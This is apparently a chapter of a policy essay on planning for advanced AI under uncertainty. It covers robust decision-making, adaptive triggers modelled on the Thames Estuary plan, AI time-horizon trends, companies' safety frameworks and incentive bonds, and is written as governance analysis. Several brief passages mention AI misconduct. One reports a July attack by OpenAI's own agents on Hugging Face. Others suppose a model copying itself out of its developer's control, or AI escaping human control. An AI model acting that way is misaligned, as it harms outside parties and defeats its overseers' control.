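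The dispute matters less if robust decision-making is a way to organise a decision and not a rule for making it. In 2006 Lempert and his colleagues wrote that their method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs that decision-makers can think about, but does not determine the best strategy. The AI example supports this claim. The analysis showed which probability mattered and roughly how precisely the government needed to know it, although regret alone couldn't show that the staged plan was right. Someone who believes in expected utility can use that result too.

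There is little evidence about how well the method works in practice. Lempert's group acknowledged in 2006 that empirical tests were needed of whether it improves decisions. In 2020 Mogensen and Thorstad considered it too young to have a suitable track record, since many of the policies it is used to choose will take decades to have their effects. They add that the failures of traditional methods are not evidence that this one is better than other alternatives to them.

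### Is there a model of AI to simulate?

To test a plan in thousands of futures, analysts need a model that calculates outcomes from assumptions. Engineers planning a city's water supply can build one because they know how reservoirs fill and empty. But nobody has a trusted model of how AI will affect jobs, wars or the balance of power. Researchers are still unsure whether using AI for AI research creates strong enough feedback to make progress accelerate by itself.

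Robust decision-making can handle part of this ignorance. Analysts don't need to know the strength of the feedback, because they can run the model with weak, moderate and strong feedback and see whether the choice of plan changes. They can also use several rival models and treat the choice between them as one more uncertainty. But they can't test a plan against a mechanism that none of the models contains.

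Leaving out a single future can change which plan comes out best. Suppose the AI example omitted a future in which any early move by the government, however small, sets off a race with a rival country. In that future, waiting costs 40 and either of the other plans costs 110. Once it is included, the largest regret is 70 for each of those two plans and still 60 for waiting, so waiting becomes the best plan by that rule. Adding a million more variations of the original three futures would not have revealed this.

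A 2026 proposal would nevertheless apply the method to AI governance. Its author argues that the subject is too complicated for a handful of scenarios, and wants someone to build a public model that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could then adapt the model, perhaps through consultants, to test their own policies. The author knew of nobody already doing this for AI governance.

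The author's example is a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips. China might block exports, block imports or invade. The chip factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact or left without workers. The United States might or might not have built factories at home, stockpiled chips or offered visas to Taiwanese engineers, and the Dutch government might or might not restrict sales of chip-making machines. These few questions give $3 \times 4 \times 2^3 \times 2 = 192$ combinations, far more than a workshop could discuss.

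This is a good argument against relying on four stories, but a weaker one for a simulation. A computer can list the 192 combinations instantly, but it is much harder to work out what each one would do to the chip supply, the chance of war and the safety of AI, and someone has to write those relations into the model. If the relations are guesses, the output will be a guess too, however many futures the model covers. The author expects no major obstacles to applying a tested method in a new field. That seems too optimistic, because the method's engineering successes came in fields that already had usable models.

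The author sees other risks. Think tanks that normally make different mistakes might all make the same one if they shared a model. AI companies could use a public model to predict what their critics will do. The think tanks may also be too busy to use a model, and the author thinks this should be checked before anything is built.

A broad model might still help find contradictions in a plan or reveal that a policy depends on an unnoticed assumption. But its results should carry little weight as evidence that a policy is safe, because the model's accuracy is in doubt. Even ten thousand successful runs would show only that the policy works if the model is right.

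The method looks more promising for narrow questions, where people better understand how the variables are related. Suppose a government agency has to test new AI models before their release. It doesn't know how many models companies will submit, how long each test will take or how quickly it can hire staff, but it can work out the queue for any combination of the three. If 10 testers each finish four tests a year, they can handle 40 models. If companies submit 60 and each test takes twice as long, the agency will finish 20 and fall 40 behind in the first year. By running many combinations, it could find out which hiring plans keep the delay acceptable and which shortage would cause problems first. This could help it make a better decision about how many people to hire, though it wouldn't show when general AI will arrive.

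## How can plans for advanced AI adapt as evidence arrives?

In adaptive planning, planners take some actions now, prepare others for later, and choose signs to monitor. They also set triggers, which are observable events or thresholds at which they will change the plan. The best-known example is a plan to protect against flooding as the sea rises by a few millimetres a year. AI changes much faster, and the companies that would have to act on a trigger often lose money by doing so.

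### London and the rising sea

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, opened in the 1980s. It protects central London from a storm surge so high that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Its designers planned for this protection to last until 2030, so the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, needed a plan for the rest of the century. The work could cost up to £9 billion and would be hard to reverse, but nobody knew how far the water would rise. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, give 90 centimetres as the most likely rise in extreme water levels by 2100 and 2.7 metres as the worst case.

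The agency's planners didn't pick one forecast and build for it. They listed the options and worked out how large a rise each could handle. An improved barrier would cope with about 2.3 metres. Beyond that London would need a new barrage, and at about 5 metres it might have to give up some land. For each option they also estimated the lead time, meaning how long it would take to put in place. The latest safe moment to decide is then

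$$\text{decision date} = \text{date the option is needed} - \text{lead time}$$

If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency will choose earlier between an improved barrier and a new one. It can also postpone that choice by raising smaller defences along the river, which makes the present system last longer. Waiting costs money because old structures need repairs, but the agency found in its analysis that the delay was worth the expense.

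*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a general method developed from this kind of planning. An action's "tipping point" is the condition under which it stops meeting its objectives, and its "sell-by date" is when that condition occurs. The tipping point doesn't depend on a forecast, since an improved barrier fails at 2.3 metres whether the sea reaches that level in 2090 or 2190. Planners need a forecast only for the sell-by date, and a rough one is enough, such as "in about 50 years, and not before 40". They can then map which actions remain possible after each tipping point, and avoid early choices that would rule out good later ones.

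In this method, planners can respond to a trigger by protecting the plan as it stands, correcting part of it or taking advantage of an unexpected opportunity. If the assumptions behind the plan have clearly failed, they reassess the whole plan.

The London plan has been through one full revision. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten indicators include sea level, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that the sea at Southend, near the river's mouth, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The planners keep the planned heights of the defences and change only the dates for raising them.

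The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that planners moved the decision about the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040, for reasons that had little to do with the sea. The chosen option must still be working by 2070, but they now allow 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. They also raised the planning time for defences downstream of the barrier from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Even with good data on the sea, they would have started too late under the old schedule because they had underestimated how long their own work would take.

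The plan is still weak evidence that the method works, since the agency hasn't reached the expensive decision yet. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that nobody can prove a planning method's value by watching one plan unless a rival plan runs alongside it.

### What RAND recommends for general AI

Sarma and colleagues at RAND apply similar ideas to general AI, mainly for the US government. They recommend some investments whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from methods quite unlike today's. Governments should hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track their capabilities over time, and set up forums for international coordination. AI companies should invest in safety research, and research funders in better ways to measure capabilities. All of these help people notice and respond to changes, so they are useful whichever kind of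 AI succeeds.

Other policies are sensible only if general AI arrives at a particular time. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense if it is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is not. Sarma and colleagues want officials to say which assumption about timing each policy relies on, and to name events that would make them reconsider it. Their examples are AI that can complete, on its own, software projects that take several weeks, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

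The measure of automated research isn't yet precise enough to use. Sarma and colleagues note that AI already speeds up programming a great deal, while people still decide the direction of research. A company might be above 50% if it counted code and far below if it counted decisions about what to study. Unless the measure specifies which to count, even someone who could see the future couldn't say whether a company would pass 50%.

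Adaptive plans also rely on different evidence for different policies. Governments should base security measures on what a model can do before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages before helping workers, but only if they have already set up a way to deliver that help. New unemployment benefits and retraining programmes take years to legislate and set up, and AI might displace workers faster than that.

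They argue that support for AI research, talent and infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline. This advice is less robust than it looks, because it depends on what a government wants. It suits a government that wants to lead in AI in every future, but a government that sees fast progress as the main danger would be paying to speed up that progress.

Readers may want to scrutinise that advice for another reason. The RAND report discloses that language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting. Human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The report recommends that institutions forecasting AI be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but three of those organisations made the models that drafted it. The recommendations may still be right, and most are easy to assess on their merits.

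### Is it safer to assume that general AI is close?

Many people argue that governments should plan for transformative AI to arrive early because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. If it came in the early 2030s and nobody was ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it came in 2050, a government that had started preparing in the 2020s could still use its experts and test methods in the meantime.

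Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, hold back openly available models and hinder people who use AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented, so these losses are easy to overlook. The argument for precaution can also justify almost any measure if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

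Each side is right about some policies. The case for acting early is strong for a team of experts, because the team is cheap and a government can disband it. The case is much weaker for a licensing law that would cost billions and be hard to repeal, so officials considering such a law have to estimate how likely advanced AI is to arrive early.

Short timelines also change which preparations are worth starting. If a training programme needs five years to produce enough specialists and general AI arrives in three, the programme will be too late, which is a reason to spend on something faster. Officials should judge each programme by the futures in which it would finish in time. Sarma and colleagues accept that if the most aggressive forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready, and they suggest starting at once with whatever can be done quickly.

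### How early must a trigger be?

The rule that London's planners use also applies to AI, but the numbers are much less forgiving. Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals and power companies from AI agents that can carry out 160-hour hacking projects, which is four weeks of work for a skilled person. The protection takes 18 months to prepare. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months and the response takes $L$ months, the government has to start when the horizon reaches

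$$h_{\text{trigger}} = \frac{h_{\text{danger}}}{2^{L/d}}$$

Recent estimates put the doubling time at about 4 months, and METR's older trend put it at about 7.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the horizon in 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| Trigger if preparation takes 18 months | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| Trigger if preparation takes 6 months | 57 hours | 88 hours |

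With a trigger, the government no longer has to predict when 160-hour agents will arrive, but it still has to predict how fast the horizon will grow after the trigger. If it assumes the horizon doubles every 7 months and starts preparing at 27 hours, but the horizon actually doubles every 4 months, the protection will be ready nearly 8 months after those agents arrive. If it assumes 4 months and starts at 7 hours, but the true doubling time is 7 months, the protection will be ready 13.5 months before they arrive.

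If being a month late does as much harm as being a month early, the government should use the 7-hour trigger only if it thinks the chance of fast growth is above 64%. If being a month late does five times as much harm, a 26% chance is enough. In that case, officials with quite different forecasts could agree on the 7-hour trigger.

The evidence in early 2026 shows how awkward this is in practice. A government that expected the horizon to double every 4 months would have wanted to start at 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, had probably passed that point in February. If the government had started then, it would have been ready in August 2027, about three months after the horizon would have reached 160 hours at that rate. A government waiting for 27 hours might not have known when its trigger had been met, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above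 16 hours.

Delays in measurement require an even earlier trigger. If outsiders publish a model's horizon three months after the company first has the model, the effective lead time rises to 21 months. With a 4-month doubling time, the trigger falls from 7 hours to about 4.

RAND's example of projects that last several weeks is therefore a useful reason to reconsider a plan, but it comes too late to be the signal for starting slow preparations. If a government began an 18-month response when AI could do 160-hour tasks, by the time it finished, AI would be able to do tasks of about 950 hours at the slower rate or 3,600 hours at the faster one.

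A shorter lead time helps more than a better forecast would. The two growth rates give triggers that differ by a factor of almost four with 18 months of preparation, but only 1.6 with 6 months. The government could cut the lead time by writing the law, hiring the staff and agreeing the contracts beforehand, much as London gains time with small defences. But the triggers would then come later, at 57 and 88 hours, which are even further beyond what METR can currently measure, so the government would also need someone to build harder tests.

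Regular reviews also need to be frequent enough for the pace of change. In the five years between the Environment Agency's checks, the sea at Southend rises about 2 centimetres at the recent rate, while an AI time horizon that kept doubling every 7 months would grow about 380-fold. Sarma and colleagues consider even annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

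### Triggers at AI companies

Leading AI companies already use triggers in their published safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), these frameworks include clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards.

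OpenAI's framework had a serious test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

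OpenAI acted on the trigger. Two days later, it began releasing a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had also paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th.

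This is better evidence for triggers than a promise would be, but it has limits. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. A company also gives up much less by restricting one use of a model than by withholding the model. And the trigger wasn't the only pressure on OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason for stronger safeguards. Nobody can tell how much OpenAI would have done without that attack.

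In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, before the pledge had required a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them.

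The change has a reasonable defence. If one company pauses and its rivals don't, the dangerous systems still arrive, and a company that cares less about safety may build them. But the leading companies are likely to be close together when the danger is greatest, so the new condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing at that point. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next training run in November, so it may still slow down without a pledge, but other people can't plan on it.

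### What would make a trigger hold?

Companies have several reasons to avoid firm triggers, according to Mengesha. A vague policy leaves managers free to respond to competitors and gives them more bargaining power with regulators. Monitoring also costs money every year, and without steady funding it becomes occasional and too late to serve as a warning. Above all, a company that slows down bears all the disadvantages of doing so but gets only a share of the benefit.

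For example, suppose two companies have each reached a dangerous threshold. A company that pauses loses 10 units of value, and each pause reduces the expected harm to each company by 6 units. If both pause, each gains 12 and loses 10, so both are better off by 2. But whatever the other company does, a company that pauses is 4 units worse off than if it had continued, because it loses 10 and gains only 6 from its own pause. So neither will pause on its own, even though both would prefer a joint pause to no pause.

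Each company could deposit a bond that it would lose if it carried on past the threshold. Pausing leaves a company 4 worse off than carrying on, so any bond above 4 would make pausing the better choice, even for a company that expects its rival to cheat. Such bonds are one of the incentives in Mengesha's proposal for a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would specify the thresholds for action, the action to be taken and the money set aside for it. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public contracts.

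The registry would also cover events that no single company's framework addresses. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. The developer, the cloud provider hosting the model and the government would all have to respond, and at present they might not have discussed such an event beforehand.

Under this proposal, a company that can lose its bond by ignoring a trigger has a good reason to choose one that it will never meet, or one so vague that nobody can prove it was met. Mengesha proposes that an independent panel with changing members set the scenarios and auditing standards, which should help prevent this. But someone outside the company would also have to run the tests, or at least see the results, and this takes both skill and legal access.

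Mengesha thinks that transparency without legal commitments may be enough to improve coordination substantially. It probably would help in a crisis, when everyone wants to know what the others will do. But Anthropic's pledge is a reason to doubt that transparency is enough when acting requires a sacrifice, because Anthropic made the pledge publicly and still removed it, also publicly.

Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation even harder. In laboratory games modelled on climate change, players must together contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Mengesha reports that when they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it and understand what is at stake. Each player doubts that the others will pay, so she keeps her own money. AI companies are in a similar position as long as they disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous.

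Other fields have reduced this problem by agreeing on definitions and duties beforehand. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents. These rules took decades to develop, partly in response to accidents, and AI incidents are harder to classify.

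### Acting too early or too late

A government that is willing to act still has to decide how much evidence to wait for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma" (as summarised in Xavier, 2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*). If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that are weak or aimed at the wrong problem. If they wait for better evidence, people may suffer harm that earlier rules could have prevented.

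Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early when harm can spread by itself. Suppose a flaw in widely used AI software causes \$1 million of damage in the first month, and the monthly damage doubles as the flaw spreads to connected systems. After six months of waiting for a full study, the damage would reach \$64 million a month. A precaution that costs \$2 million a month would have cost \$12 million over the same period. Kolt and colleagues compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good at the start, when people know least. They suggest that regulators should sometimes tighten safety standards based on a test's interim results.

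The argument doesn't apply to harms that grow slowly. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the damage increases with the number of users, and waiting six months for a proper study does much less harm. Kolt and colleagues accept this and tell regulators to look first at how closely an AI system is connected to others.

Acting on early evidence also means more false alarms. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous capability, and a quick test flags 90% of those models but also 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, the test will flag 9 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones, so two alarms in three will be false. If each alarm stopped a release for months, companies would soon press for a laxer test. But false alarms are tolerable if they lead only to closer testing and tighter security. OpenAI handled Astra in roughly this way, with a warning in August and a firm decision in September.

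People disagree about whether triggers should work automatically. Xavier wants public bodies to write "if-then" rules under which certain capabilities or incidents lead to stricter controls or a system's suspension without further debate. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in open-ended standards, because nobody can list every contingency beforehand. It is unclear, for example, what information would lead the European Union to add a type of AI to its list of high-risk systems, and they don't think this is necessarily a defect. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires", noting that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy very much.

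That history can also support the other side. Policy may have stayed the same because nobody had committed to doing anything when those milestones arrived. Requiring officials to hold a review by a fixed date seems the best compromise for most policies, since they must make a decision but remain free to choose what it is. If the harm would spread within days, a review is too slow, and the government needs an automatic response, preferably one it can easily reverse.

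An adaptive policy can also change in the wrong direction. Any president could change the US executive order on AI of October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governments can change a flexible policy in response to new evidence, but they can just as easily change it in response to an election.

### Preparing for whatever comes

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, put less weight on spotting the right moment to act. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends building resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks that nobody has predicted. A government can improve its cyber defences, technical expertise and reporting of AI incidents without knowing which danger will come first. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could affect everybody.

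Resilience has a strong argument in its favour, which is that prevention will sometimes fail. Suppose the safeguards on each new model have a 99% chance of holding. The chance that they hold for 50 models in a row is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

so there is a 39% chance of at least one failure. Mengesha makes a similar point, and finds that existing policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the response.

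People who expect much more capable AI soon reply that society might not be able to recover from some disasters and apply what it had learned, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control or someone releasing an extremely deadly engineered virus. They also doubt that there will be time to adapt, because hospitals and power companies take many years to replace their software, while attackers can start using a new model on the day it appears. Mengesha agrees that prevention is still the better investment for the most extreme risks.

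The disagreement is partly about which dangers are realistic, and more resilience wouldn't settle it. But it matters less for the next budget than it seems to, because better cyber defences and incident reports are useful under either view, as is the technical expertise that RAND recommends governments build on any timeline. The main conflict is over openly available models. Defenders can study and adapt them freely, which helps if attacks are frequent and survivable. But nobody can recall a model after its release, so if a single misuse could be catastrophic, a government would have to restrict such models before it had evidence of harm, because a restriction triggered later would come too late.
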